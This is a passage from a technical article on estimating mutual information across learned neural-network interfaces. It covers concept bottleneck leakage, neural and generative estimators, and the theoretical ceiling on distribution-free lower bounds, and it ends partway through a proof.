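# Limits of estimating mutual information across learned neural interfaces

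## What an audit of an interface would measure

A neural network is a long calculation divided into parts, and the variables that carry information from one part to another form an interface. Engineers sometimes want an interface to be narrow, so that little information can pass, or readable, so that a person can see what passes. An audit checks whether the interface has the intended property. The natural measure is mutual information, a quantity from Claude Shannon's theory of communication that expresses, as a single number, how much one variable reveals about another. It can be defined in a few lines but is much harder to estimate from data, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can do so reliably for the interfaces inside modern networks.

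### Two interfaces

A hidden layer is the simplest example of a learned interface. A network that classifies photographs turns the pixels into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, the layer's activations. In a simple network, the next layer computes its own list only from those numbers. Training gives the numbers whatever values help the final answer, without anyone assigning them a meaning.

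A concept bottleneck model, by contrast, has an interface that people are supposed to be able to read. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) describes the model as two functions applied in sequence. The function g maps the input x to a list of concept scores, and f maps those scores to a label, so the prediction f(g(x)) depends on the input only through the scores. In one application, the input is a knee X-ray, the ten concepts are clinical findings such as bone spurs, and the label is the severity of arthritis. In the other, the input is a photograph of a bird, the concepts are 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing color, and the label is one of 200 species. The design is attractive because a person can intervene. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artifact of the image can replace the predicted score with the true value, and f then computes a new answer.

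How much information the scores can carry depends on what kind of numbers they are. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, distinguishes hard models, which pass only zeros and ones to f, from soft models, which pass probabilities (0.93 for one bird and 0.71 for another, where a hard model would pass 1 for both). Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, gave each concept a vector instead of a single number. Their network computes one vector for the concept's presence and another for its absence, then passes f an average of the two, weighted by the probability that the concept is present. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, notes that some designs also include a side channel that takes other features of the input straight to f. An auditor has to count that channel as part of the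 interface, or the audit will miss the information that passes through it.

The extra decimals matter because they can carry information that the true concept values do not contain, which researchers call leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumor grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts cover. During training, the model can learn to encode signs of metastasis in its tumor-grade score. The clinician then reads the score as tumor grade, but f also responds to the signs of metastasis, so correcting the grade may change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

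### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

in bits. (Natural logarithms give nats instead; one nat is about 1.44 bits.) Latham and Roudi (2009), in *Mutual information*, offer a concrete reading: someone who knows the probabilities and asks yes-or-no questions in the best possible way needs, on average, between H(X) and H(X) + 1 questions to find the value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among 200 equally likely bird species has about 7.6 bits. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after someone observes Y. Mutual information is the difference that the observation makes:

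I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

There is a second way to write it, which uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For two distributions P and Q, this is D(P‖Q) = Σ P(z) log₂ [P(z)/Q(z)]. It is zero when P and Q agree and positive otherwise, though it is not a true distance, because swapping P and Q generally changes the result. Mutual information is the divergence between the pairs (x, y) as they actually occur and the pairs that would occur if X and Y were independent:

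I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))].

A small table shows that the two forms agree. Suppose half the birds in a collection have black wings, and a hard concept score for black wings is correct for 90% of the birds with black wings and 90% of the others.

| | Score 0 | Score 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing not black | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Wing black | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

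Before anyone sees the score, the uncertainty about the wing is 1 bit. Afterwards, the odds are nine to one, and the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.469 bits. The score therefore provides only 0.531 bits about the wing, even though it is 90% accurate. We can also calculate this by comparing the joint probabilities with those under independence, where every cell would hold 0.25. The two cells where wing and score agree contribute 2 × 0.45 × log₂(0.45/0.25), about 0.763. The two where they disagree contribute 2 × 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.25), about −0.232. The sum is again 0.531 bits. The two methods always agree because p(x,y)/p(y) is p(x|y), so the logarithm splits into two terms whose averages are H(X) and −H(X|Y).

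For continuous variables, integrals replace the sums. Pinning down a real number exactly would take infinitely many questions, but the number of questions that an observation saves can still be finite. (It can also be infinite, as it often is in networks that compute without any randomness.)

An audit relies heavily on the data processing inequality. If a process produces Z from Y alone, without further access to X, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). This holds because Z adds nothing about X once Y is known, and seeing Y as well as Z cannot increase the uncertainty about X. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a concept bottleneck model that runs from the input to a hidden layer, the concepts, and finally the label. The concepts in such a model cannot hold more information about the input than the hidden layer does.

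The other property is invariance under invertible recoding. If g is one-to-one, so that Y can be recovered from g(Y), then I(X;g(Y)) = I(X;Y). *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) notes that this follows from applying the data processing inequality in both directions. *Estimating Mutual Information* (Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger) shows that it holds for smooth maps because recoding multiplies the top and bottom of the ratio inside the logarithm by the same stretching factors, which cancel. The entropy of a continuous variable is not invariant in this way. Multiplying one activation by 1,000 raises its entropy by about 10 bits but does not change its mutual information with any other variable.

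Because mutual information is invariant under invertible recoding, an auditor need not worry about whether a soft model passes its probabilities or the raw scores behind them, since in exact arithmetic either determines the other. But a fixed secret code is also an invertible recoding. It could make an interface unreadable to any person or practical program without changing the mutual information, which includes information that no one can extract.

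### Four questions that people run together

"How much information crosses this interface?" can mean at least four different things.

An audit could measure an interface's capacity, which is the largest mutual information between what goes in and what comes out, over all possible distributions of inputs. For a list of numbers that a computer stores without noise, the capacity is the number of bits of storage. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) calculate that a vector of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each has a capacity of 32,768 bits, enough for about 1,931 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process). They then kept a language model fixed and adjusted a single input vector, separately for each text, until the model could reproduce the text from it. With the larger model Llama-3.1-8B, they recovered texts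 of up to 1,568 tokens at a required accuracy of 99%. Earlier methods, which trained a network to compress the text, typically stored no more than about ten tokens per vector without loss. An interface's capacity can therefore be a hundred or more times what a trained network puts into it.

A concept bottleneck can have room for far more information than its task requires. Identifying one of 200 bird species takes fewer than 8 bits, but hard scores for 112 bird attributes can carry up to 112 bits, and soft scores stored as 32-bit numbers can carry up to 3,584.

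An audit could also measure how much the interface carries about the whole input. In language models, the hidden states seem to carry all of it. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in standard models with random starting weights, two different prompts lead to different hidden states at the last token with probability one, and that ordinary training preserves this. The proof requires components that are smooth in a technical sense, and deliberately rounding the numbers can break the result. Still, in billions of tests on six models, they found no two prompts that produced the same state. They also built an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from one layer's hidden states at every position. It tries candidate tokens for the first position until one reproduces the observed state, keeps that token, and moves on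 to the next position.

If different prompts always give different states, the mutual information between prompt and state equals the entropy of the prompts, whatever the model has learned. It is therefore nearly useless for telling a well-behaved model from a badly behaved one. It also doesn't measure how much computation is needed to recover the prompt from the state. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that recovery has a single correct answer and that "the difficulty lies in computing it efficiently."

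An auditor of the biopsy model wants a narrower measurement of how much information the interface carries about one named variable, such as whether the cancer has spread. This amount cannot exceed the variable's entropy, so for a yes-or-no question it is at most 1 bit. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that training these models pushes each component of the interface to encode *all* of its concept, but does not make it encode *only* that concept. A component could even encode the entire input and still predict its concept perfectly. The paper's condition for "only" is that the conditional mutual information I(Z;X|C) be zero, which means that someone who already knows the true concept C would learn nothing more about the input X from the component Z.

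Finally, an audit can measure how much of the information the next module uses. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a vision model they had trained to count shapes in simple images. They used probes, small models trained to predict a chosen variable from an interface. In the final layers, probes on the image patches containing shapes recovered the total count with over 90% accuracy. Yet when Huang and Chang replaced those patches' activations with activations from an image with a different count, the model's answer did not change. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly, but replacing the activations changed the answer.

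Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (*Decodability is Not Causality*, 2026) found a similar mismatch in a language model answering true-or-false questions. Only about 12% of the features that a truthfulness probe weighted most heavily were also among those the model's answer was most sensitive to. Removing features that were in both groups flipped up to 27% of answers, while removing the same number that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%.

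By the data processing inequality, the mutual information between a variable and the interface is an upper limit on how much information the model's answer can carry about that variable, provided there is no side channel. But the next module may not use much of what the interface holds, and finding out what it uses takes an experiment that changes the interface and observes the output.

### Showing presence and showing absence

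An auditor who suspects a leak needs a lower bound on the mutual information. One successful reader, meaning a model that predicts something from the interface's content, is enough to provide one. Suppose a reader given only the concept scores correctly predicts whether the cancer has spread for nine patients in ten, in a population where half have metastases. The reader's output comes from the interface alone, so the interface must hold at least as much information about metastasis as that output does, which is at least the 0.531 bits of the wing example. Sampling error aside, the bound doesn't depend on anything else about the network, and a better reader could only raise it.

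To vouch for an interface, an auditor needs an upper bound on the information that passes through it. A reader's failure to extract information proves very little, because another reader might succeed, and recoding can defeat a given reader without removing any information. The interface's capacity is a safe upper bound. For example, a hard bottleneck of 112 binary attributes passes at most 112 bits, whatever the rest of the network does. But 112 bits is enough to carry many hidden yes-or-no facts about a patient or a bird. A tighter bound has to account for every possible reader or rely on assumptions about how the data are distributed.

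People usually want assurance that information is absent from a bottleneck, but many of the available tools are designed to show that it is present. For example, Foresti and colleagues note that the usual training objectives for one popular class of neural estimators give lower bounds on mutual information.

### Three views

Some researchers hold that neural networks trained as estimators can measure mutual information even in large models, although Foresti and colleagues found no type of estimator that performs best in every case. Others answer that no method can certify a large value from a realistic number of samples without assumptions about the data. *Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data with error bars* (Holmes and Nemenman, 2019) states more generally that universally good estimators provably do not exist. A third group wants auditors to measure what a specified, limited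 family of readers can extract, called usable information or V-information. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) connects this quantity with probing. The groups disagree about whether mutual information is well defined in a deterministic network, whether newer estimators overcome the sample limit, whether anyone can show that little information crosses the interface, and whether leakage scores track how concept bottleneck models behave.

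## The view that learned estimators can measure it

Mutual information depends only on the joint distribution of two variables, so it has a value even if nobody can write that distribution down. Researchers who trust learned estimators treat finding that value as an ordinary statistical problem of collecting samples, fitting a model and computing the number. They have particular reason for optimism about interfaces because samples are easy to collect. A neuroscientist may have only a few thousand recordings, but anyone with access to a trained network can run it on a million inputs and save the activations. Neural networks are also good at learning distributions from samples. A language model assigns a probability to every possible text, and an image generator must capture a great deal about how pixels vary together to produce convincing photographs.

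The view began with *Mutual Information Neural Estimation* (Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues, 2018), which claimed that gradient descent on a neural network can estimate the mutual information between high-dimensional continuous variables. Even the view's best-known critics, McAllester and Stratos (2020), give it some support. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, they proved a limit on the values that anyone can certify from samples without assumptions about the data, but they also wrote that estimators without guarantees might still be useful in practice, and they proposed one.

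An estimate of mutual information can be close to the true value, and may even be the most accurate one available, without being a lower or upper bound on it. But an auditor who relies on such an estimate is trusting the fitted model.

### A case with a known answer

Researchers usually test an estimator on correlated Gaussians because they can calculate the exact mutual information. In this test, X and Y are each lists of d standard normal variables. Each X_i has correlation ρ with its partner Y_i, and different pairs are independent.

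The entropy of a standard normal variable is ½ ln(2πe), about 1.419 nats. Once someone has seen Y_i, X_i still follows a normal distribution, but with mean ρY_i and the smaller variance 1 − ρ². Its entropy is then ½ ln(2πe(1 − ρ²)). The difference between the two is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), and because the pairs are independent, their contributions add up:

I(X;Y) = −(d/2) ln(1 − ρ²).

With ρ = 0.9, each pair contributes 0.830 nats. With d = 128, the size McAllester and Stratos used in their experiments, the total is 106.3 nats, or about 153 bits. Researchers can make the problem harder and still know the true value by applying invertible transformations to X and Y separately, which leave mutual information unchanged.

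### Counting neighbours

The standard method before neural networks was KSG, which is named after the initials of Kraskov and colleagues and involves no training. For one sample (x_i, y_i) out of N, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, where the distance between two samples is the larger of their distances in x and in y. It then counts the samples within that distance in x alone (n_x) and in y alone (n_y).

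If X and Y were independent, about n_x n_y / N samples would lie within the distance in both. With N = 10,000, n_x = 30 and n_y = 100, that would be 0.3 samples. Finding three there instead means that these values of x and y occur together about ten times as often as chance would predict, so this sample contributes a little over 2 nats. The estimate averages such contributions over all the samples:

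I ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ⟨ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)⟩.

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers and corrects it for small counts. Kraskov and colleagues use one distance to estimate all three entropies so that much of the error cancels. Estimating the entropies separately and then combining them would be simpler, but each estimate would use a different distance and so have a different error.

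The result is neither an upper nor a lower bound. In simulations it averaged zero whenever the variables were independent. Kraskov and colleagues conjectured that this holds exactly but could not prove it. But the method assumes that the probability density hardly changes between a sample and its k-th neighbour. In the Gaussian example the samples have 256 dimensions, and even the nearest neighbour is far away, so the assumption fails.

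### Training a critic

Variational estimators train a network, called the critic, to distinguish true pairs (x, y) from pairs made by shuffling the y values. They then estimate mutual information from the critic's scores, without modelling the density. The method is based on a result by Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan.

Let P be the distribution of true pairs and Q the distribution of shuffled pairs, so that the mutual information is D(P‖Q). Let T be any function that gives each pair a score. Use the scores to reweight Q, making high-scoring pairs more likely and low-scoring pairs less likely. The reweighted distribution G has density

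g = q e^T / Z, where Z = E_Q[e^T].

The constant Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Now split the logarithm of p/q into two parts, log(p/g) + log(g/q), and average both over true pairs. The first part averages to D(P‖G). The second is T − log Z, by the definition of g. Therefore

D(P‖Q) = D(P‖G) + E_P[T] − log E_Q[e^T].

A divergence is never negative, so dropping D(P‖G) leaves a lower bound:

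I(X;Y) ≥ E_P[T] − log E_Q[e^T].

By the same proof, the shortfall is D(P‖G), the divergence between the true pairs and the reweighted shuffled ones. It is zero when T equals log(p/q) plus any constant. In the Gaussian example with ρ = 0.9, the best critic adds about 4.74xy − 2.13(x² + y²) to the score for each coordinate pair, a simple function that a small network can approximate well.

Belghazi and colleagues call their estimator MINE. At each training step it

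1. takes a batch of true pairs and has the critic score them;
2. shuffles the y values across samples and has the critic score the mismatched pairs;
3. subtracts the log of the mean exponential score of the mismatched pairs from the mean score of the true pairs;
4. adjusts the critic's weights to increase the result.

The estimate is the value at which the result stops rising. The gradient of the logarithm contains a ratio of two batch averages, which is biased in small batches. To correct for this, Belghazi and colleagues replace the denominator with a moving average over recent batches.

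They also proved that MINE is consistent, which means that with a suitable critic and enough samples, the estimate comes within any chosen distance of the true value. The proof relies on the facts that a large enough network can approximate the best critic and that, for a network with bounded weights, sample averages converge to the true averages for all settings of the weights at once. (They also claimed that the number of samples needed grows slowly, but McAllester and Stratos found an error in that proof.) *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences* (2021) later derived error bounds that account for the network's finite size. *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) points out that a richer network can get closer to the best critic, but its sample averages are harder to control.

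MINE's formula is a lower bound on mutual information, but the estimate it computes from samples is not. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) traces the problem to the logarithm. The formula contains the logarithm of a true average, but MINE can only take the logarithm of an average over samples, which tends to be too low. Since MINE subtracts this term, the error raises the estimate, while an imperfect critic lowers it. The estimate is guaranteed to be a lower bound only in the limit of infinitely many samples.

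*NMINE* (Eerikinharju, Tuononen and Hautamäki, 2026), a current descendant, gives up the bound by design. It trains three critics. One compares the true pairs with uniform noise, and the other two do the same for X alone and Y alone. Subtracting the second and third divergences from the first gives the mutual information, but the critics estimate lower bounds on these divergences, and the difference between those estimates is not a bound. NMINE then divides the result by an estimate of the entropy of Y so that researchers can compare scores across datasets.

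#### Removing the logarithm

An older bound, known as NWJ after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, avoids the problem with the logarithm. For any positive number z, log z ≤ z/e. Applying this to the second term of the Donsker-Varadhan bound gives

I(X;Y) ≥ E_P[T] − E_Q[e^(T−1)].

Both terms are now plain averages. If an investigator fixes the critic and evaluates it on fresh samples, the estimate of the bound is unbiased, so its average is a true lower bound on the mutual information. A single run can still exceed the true value, and the exponential makes estimates vary widely between runs when the mutual information is large.

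NWJ is looser than Donsker-Varadhan for any given critic, as Belghazi and colleagues note. Its best critic is exactly 1 + log(p/q), so adding a constant to that critic's scores worsens the NWJ bound but doesn't change the Donsker-Varadhan bound. Poole and colleagues combined the two by showing that MINE's moving-average correction computes the exact gradient of another bound in the same family. An investigator can therefore train a critic as MINE does and report the value of this valid bound.

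#### Why InfoNCE has a ceiling

InfoNCE, originally a training objective for learning representations, gives the critic a multiple-choice test. From a batch of K true pairs, it takes one x and asks the critic to pick out its partner among the K values of y. The estimate is the average, over the batch, of

log [ e^(T(x_i, y_i)) / ( (1/K) Σ_j e^(T(x_i, y_j)) ) ].

Poole and colleagues were the first to prove that the average of this quantity over batches is a lower bound on mutual information. The quantity also varies much less between batches than NWJ does.

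InfoNCE's low variance comes with an upper limit on its estimate. The sum in the denominator runs over all K candidates, including the true partner, so the denominator is at least 1/K times the numerator. The ratio therefore can't exceed K, and its logarithm can't exceed ln K. Even a perfect critic can't pass this limit, because picking the right item out of K gives at most ln K nats of information. For a batch of 128, the limit is 4.85 nats. InfoNCE would need a batch of about 10^46 pairs to reach the 106.3 nats of the Gaussian example.

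The ceiling may not matter when the mutual information is small. Whether a patient's cancer has spread is a yes-or-no question, so an interface can reveal at most 0.69 nats about it, which is below the ceiling of 2.77 nats for a batch of 16. The ceiling matters when an auditor asks how much an interface reveals about a whole image or document.

### Modelling the distributions

Generative estimators learn the distributions themselves and calculate mutual information from the fitted models. They can use the networks and training methods used to generate text and images, and they have become the main approach to estimating large values.

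#### Subtracting two entropies

McAllester and Stratos start from the definition I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) and fit one model to each term. The first model, q(x), predicts X without Y, and the second, q(x|y), predicts X given Y. They train both to minimize cross-entropy, the average of −ln q over the samples, which is also the standard training objective for language models. The estimate is the first model's cross-entropy minus the second's.

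In the Gaussian example, a perfect first model has a cross-entropy of 181.6 nats. A perfect second model learns that each X_i is centred on 0.9Y_i and has a cross-entropy of 75.3 nats. The difference is 106.3 nats.

Each term is easy to measure, even when it is large. McAllester and Stratos cap the loss on any one sample, so a model's cross-entropy is the mean of a bounded variable, and no rare event can dominate the average as it can when a formula contains an exponential. With a cap of 500 nats, for example, a million fresh samples are enough to estimate the cross-entropy of a given model to within 0.7 nats with 95% confidence.

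A model's cross-entropy is never lower than the true entropy, so each term is an upper bound, but their difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information. Error in the first model raises the estimate and error in the second lowers it, so the estimate is accurate only when the two errors are about equal.

One useful exception is when an auditor already knows H(X). Only the second model is then needed, and its shortfall can only lower the estimate, so the estimate is a lower bound. Poole and colleagues credit this bound to Barber and Agakov. The exception often applies to concept bottlenecks, because X may be a single label whose frequency the auditor knows, such as metastasis in half the patients. The second model is then a probe that outputs probabilities.

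#### Simplifying each variable first

Real activations do not follow a Gaussian distribution, but a flexible recoding can bring them closer to one. *Mutual Information Estimation via Normalizing Flows* (Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2024) does this with normalizing flows, which are invertible networks whose stretching at each point is easy to calculate. One flow recodes X and another recodes Y. Each flow is invertible and takes only its own variable as input, so the recoding does not change the mutual information.

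Training adjusts the two flows together so that the recoded pair looks as much as possible like a correlated Gaussian. In the simplest version, the target is the Gaussian example itself, except that each coordinate pair has its own correlation ρ_j. The estimate is then

I ≈ −½ Σ_j ln(1 − ρ_j²).

The method learns two recodings and a list of correlations. If the data already have the Gaussian form, the flows don't need to change them, and 128 correlations of 0.9 give 106.3 nats of mutual information.

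Butakov and colleagues proved that the error is no larger than the divergence between the distribution of the recoded pairs and the fitted Gaussian. They also proved that the estimate is a lower bound if each recoded variable is exactly Gaussian on its own. Flows trained on finite data make the variables only approximately Gaussian, so in practice the estimate is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

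The error can be very large, as one of their own examples shows. One variable is standard normal, and the other is the same number with its sign flipped at random. Both are Gaussian and their correlation is zero, so the formula gives zero. But the true mutual information is infinite, because each variable determines the other's absolute value exactly. A more general version of the method replaces the Gaussian with a richer model and averages the logarithm of its density ratio over the samples. This version is consistent if the model is flexible enough, but it takes more computation.

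In *Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas*, Chen, Ou and colleagues (2025) more cleanly separate modelling each variable from modelling the dependence between them. They first train a flow on each variable alone and use it to turn the values into ranks, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Ranking removes everything particular to X or Y and leaves only their dependence, which statisticians call a copula. The copula's density at a pair of ranks equals p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y)), and the average of its logarithm is the mutual information.

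Chen and colleagues fit the copula as a mixture of simple Gaussian copulas, doubling the number of components until predictions on held-out data stop improving. They accept the critics' point that an estimator with no assumptions needs exponentially many samples, so they make assumptions only about the dependence and leave the flows free to fit variables of any shape. The estimate is consistent, but it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. With perfect ranks it would be a lower bound on average, because a wrong copula scores worse than the right one on fresh data. Imperfect ranks keep some of the structure of X and Y, which can then appear as dependence in the fitted copula.

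### Comparing two denoisers

The newest family of generative estimators uses diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. To train a diffusion model, researchers add random noise to data and teach a network to remove it. The network thereby learns the score, the gradient of the log density of the noisy data. At each point, the score gives the direction in which the noisy data become denser.

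If Y carries information about X, then knowing Y helps to remove noise from X. Franzese, Bounoua and Michiardi (2023), in *MINDE*, turn this into a measurement. They train one network to denoise X in two ways, with Y as an extra input and with Y blanked out. They then add noise to X gradually and integrate the squared gap between the two scores:

I(X;Y) = ∫ (g_t²/2) E‖s_t(X_t | Y) − s_t(X_t)‖² dt,

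where X_t is X after noise has accumulated up to time t, g_t sets how fast it accumulates, and s_t is the score. The integral runs until the noise has drowned out the data and the two scores agree.

In the Gaussian example we can solve the integral by hand. After noise of variance v enters one coordinate, the score without Y is −x/(1 + v), and the score with Y is −(x − ρy)/(1 − ρ² + v). The average squared gap between them is

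1/(1 − ρ² + v) − 1/(1 + v).

For ρ = 0.9 the gap is 4.26 with no noise, 0.34 when the noise is as strong as the signal (v = 1), and 0.007 at v = 10. Half the area under this curve is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), or 0.830 nats, so 128 coordinates again give 106.3 nats. The formula therefore reaches a large total by adding many moderate differences, without averaging an exponential.

*On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* (2025) derives the MINDE formula in another way. It also discusses a related signal-processing result that links mutual information to the smallest possible error in recovering a signal from a noisy copy.

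One variant of MINDE adds noise to both variables and compares the score of the pair with the scores of each variable given a clean copy of the other. Other variants compute entropies from the scores and subtract them.

MINDE's estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound, since errors in the scores can raise or lower it. If the network makes the same error with and without Y, the error cancels. Franzese and colleagues consider the lack of a bound an advantage, because it "frees our estimation guarantees from the pessimistic results" of McAllester and Stratos. This is true in the narrow sense that the theorem limits the size of estimates that have a distribution-free guarantee, and MINDE's estimate has none.

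Later methods keep the idea but change what the network learns. InfoBridge, which Foresti and colleagues describe, uses random paths with fixed endpoints, and its formula is exact apart from errors in the learned network. *FMMI* (2025) trains a velocity field that gradually moves the cloud of true pairs onto the cloud of shuffled pairs. Shuffled pairs have more entropy than true ones, and the difference is exactly the mutual information. As the points move, the entropy rises at the rate at which the cloud expands, called the divergence of the field (unrelated to the divergence between distributions). FMMI estimates the mutual information by averaging this rate along the path. Errors in the field can again make the estimate too high or too low.

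### Estimators trained in advance

All the neural methods described so far train a new network for each pair of variables. An auditor who wanted to check 112 concept scores against 50 hidden facts would have to train 5,600 networks. Since 2025, several groups have each trained a single network in advance that takes a new dataset and returns an estimate immediately.

In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) treat estimation as a prediction task. They simulated 625,000 datasets from distributions with known mutual information, using 16 families of distributions and various invertible recodings. Each dataset held between 10 and 500 samples of variables with 2 to 32 dimensions. They then trained a network that takes in a whole dataset and outputs an estimate directly, without using a formula for mutual information. Training minimized the squared difference between the estimate and the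 true value.

Under its training objective, an ideal version of MIST would output the average mutual information of all the simulated distributions that could have produced the data, weighted by how likely each is. Its estimate therefore depends on which distributions the researchers chose to simulate, especially when there are few samples and many distributions fit them. A second version of MIST predicts quantiles to give a range, which depends on the same choice. Gritsai and colleagues say they are trading theoretical guarantees for flexibility and speed, and the estimate is not a bound. The Gaussian example, with 128 dimensions and 106.3 nats, lies well outside the training data, where mutual information is at most 40 nats. MIST includes a check that flags data very unlike its simulations.

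*InfoAtlas* (2026) pretrains a network that takes a dataset and outputs all the weights of a Donsker-Varadhan critic in one pass. The usual formula then gives the estimate. The Donsker-Varadhan inequality holds for any critic, so poor weights loosen the underlying bound but don't invalidate it. The estimate still has MINE's weakness, because the formula takes the logarithm of a sample average.

*ALICE* (Franzese, Rossi and Michiardi, 2026) does the same for the diffusion family. Its transformer receives a noisy point, along with clean samples from an unfamiliar distribution as context, and predicts the average direction from the noise back to the data at that point. To estimate mutual information, ALICE runs the network three times on each test pair, adding the same noise to both variables, then to X only, then to Y only. It weights the squared differences between the outputs by the noise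 level and averages them to get the estimate.

ALICE learns only to remove noise, so unlike MIST, it can train on simulated distributions whose mutual information is unknown. Franzese and colleagues trained it entirely on synthetic data and then applied it to biology, genetics and neuroscience. They see its main use in fields where samples are scarce, but its speed would also help an auditor who has plenty of samples and many pairs of variables to check.

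ALICE's estimate is also neither an upper nor a lower bound, and it has a bias that matters when little information crosses the interface. The estimate is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. If X and Y are independent, the true differences are all zero, and any inconsistency in the network's outputs makes the estimate positive. The MINDE formula above has the same property. Methods that subtract one entropy from another can give negative estimates.

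### Trust without a guarantee

Most of these estimators give no bound, so their users have to justify them in other ways. One way is to test them on simulated data whose mutual information is known, but an estimator that works on Gaussians may still fail on activations. Researchers have therefore looked for checks that work on real data, where the true value is unknown.

Shuffling paired data reduces the true mutual information to about zero, which gives a known value to check an estimator against. McAllester and Stratos applied their difference-of-entropies method to English sentences and their German translations and got 54.7 bits per pair. After they shuffled the translations, they got −2.6 bits. Mutual information can't be negative, but this value is small next to 54.7 and gives a rough idea of the error.

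Other checks use known properties of mutual information. In the MINDE paper, Franzese and colleagues ran three of them on images of handwritten digits. Revealing more rows of an image should never reduce the estimate. Adding a second copy with fewer rows should leave it unchanged, because the copy contains nothing new. Two independent images should together give twice the value of one. All the versions of MINDE did well on all three. These tests can expose a bad estimator, but they can't confirm that its estimates are right, because an estimator that always returned half the true value would also pass.

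*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) gives a more explicit condition for success. It argues that neural estimators can be reliable when two variables depend on each other through a small number of hidden factors, however many dimensions the variables have. Its protocol adds bias correction, confidence intervals and checks that the estimate is statistically consistent. The condition is plausible for many interfaces. For example, a concept score that leaks whether a cancer has spread may share only one hidden factor with the diagnosis. The condition is much less plausible for an interface that has learned to store an entire input, which may involve as many factors as the input has details.

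## The view that large values cannot be certified from samples

Most of the estimates described so far come without a guarantee. An auditor who wants one could ask for a high-confidence lower bound, a number computed from samples that lies at or below the true mutual information with a stated probability. If the auditor also wants to assume nothing about the data, the bound must be distribution-free, which means valid for every possible distribution. McAllester and Stratos proved that a bound of this kind almost always comes out small, however much information crosses the interface. (They posted the proof in 2018 and published it in 2020.)

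Samples reveal very little about rare events. Suppose an auditor runs a million photographs through a network and never sees the same photograph or the same activations twice. The records would look much the same whether there were 10^15 equally likely photographs or 10^100. If each photograph has its own activations, the mutual information is about 35 nats in the first case and 230 in the second. A lower bound that has to be valid in both cases can't go above about 35 nats.

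### The ceiling

Let B be any rule that turns N samples of (X, Y) into a number. Suppose that, whatever the distribution of X and Y, this number lies at or below I(X;Y) with probability at least 0.99. Then for every distribution, and for N of at least 50,

B ≤ 2 ln N + 5 nats

with probability at least 0.96.

| Samples | Ceiling in nats | Ceiling in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.8 | 18.5 |
| 10,000 | 23.4 | 33.8 |
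| 1 million | 32.6 | 47.1 |
| 1 billion | 46.4 | 67.0 |
| 9.2 × 10^13 | 69.3 | 100 |
| 10^22 | 106.3 | 153 |

Doubling the number of samples raises the ceiling by only 2 bits. Certifying 100 bits takes at least 9 × 10^13 samples, and certifying the 106.3 nats of the Gaussian example takes at least 10^22. The theorem gives only a minimum, so even that many samples might not be enough.

Like InfoNCE's limit, the ceiling matters only when the mutual information is large. With a million samples, the ceiling is 47 bits, so it would not prevent an auditor from showing that a bird classifier's bottleneck carries more than the 8 bits its task requires.

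### Hiding a difference from the samples

McAllester and Stratos prove a simpler result about divergences before they turn to mutual information. As in the Donsker-Varadhan bound, P is the distribution of true pairs and Q that of shuffled pairs. Suppose the auditor knows P exactly and has N samples from Q, where N ≥ 2. If the auditor's bound B is at most D(P‖Q) with probability at least 1 − δ for every P and Q, then B is at most ln N with probability at least 1 − 4δ.

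The proof replaces Q with a slightly different distribution that is much closer to P.

1. Mix a small share of P into Q to get Q̃ = (1 − 1/N)Q + (1/N)P.
2. Every outcome is at least 1/N times as likely under Q̃ as under P. The ratio p/q̃ therefore never exceeds N, and D(P‖Q̃) is at most ln N.
3. To draw a sample from Q̃, toss a coin that lands heads with probability 1/N. On heads, draw from P, and on tails, draw from Q. The chance that all N tosses land tails is (1 − 1/N)^N, which is 1/4 for N = 2 and rises towards 1/e, about 0.37. When they all land tails, the auditor has N ordinary samples from Q.
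4. The bound must also be valid for Q̃, so on samples from Q̃ it exceeds ln N with probability at most δ. One way for it to exceed ln N is for every toss to land tails and for B then to exceed ln N on samples from Q. The probability of this is at least 1/4 times the probability that B exceeds ln N on samples from Q. That second probability is therefore at most 4δ.

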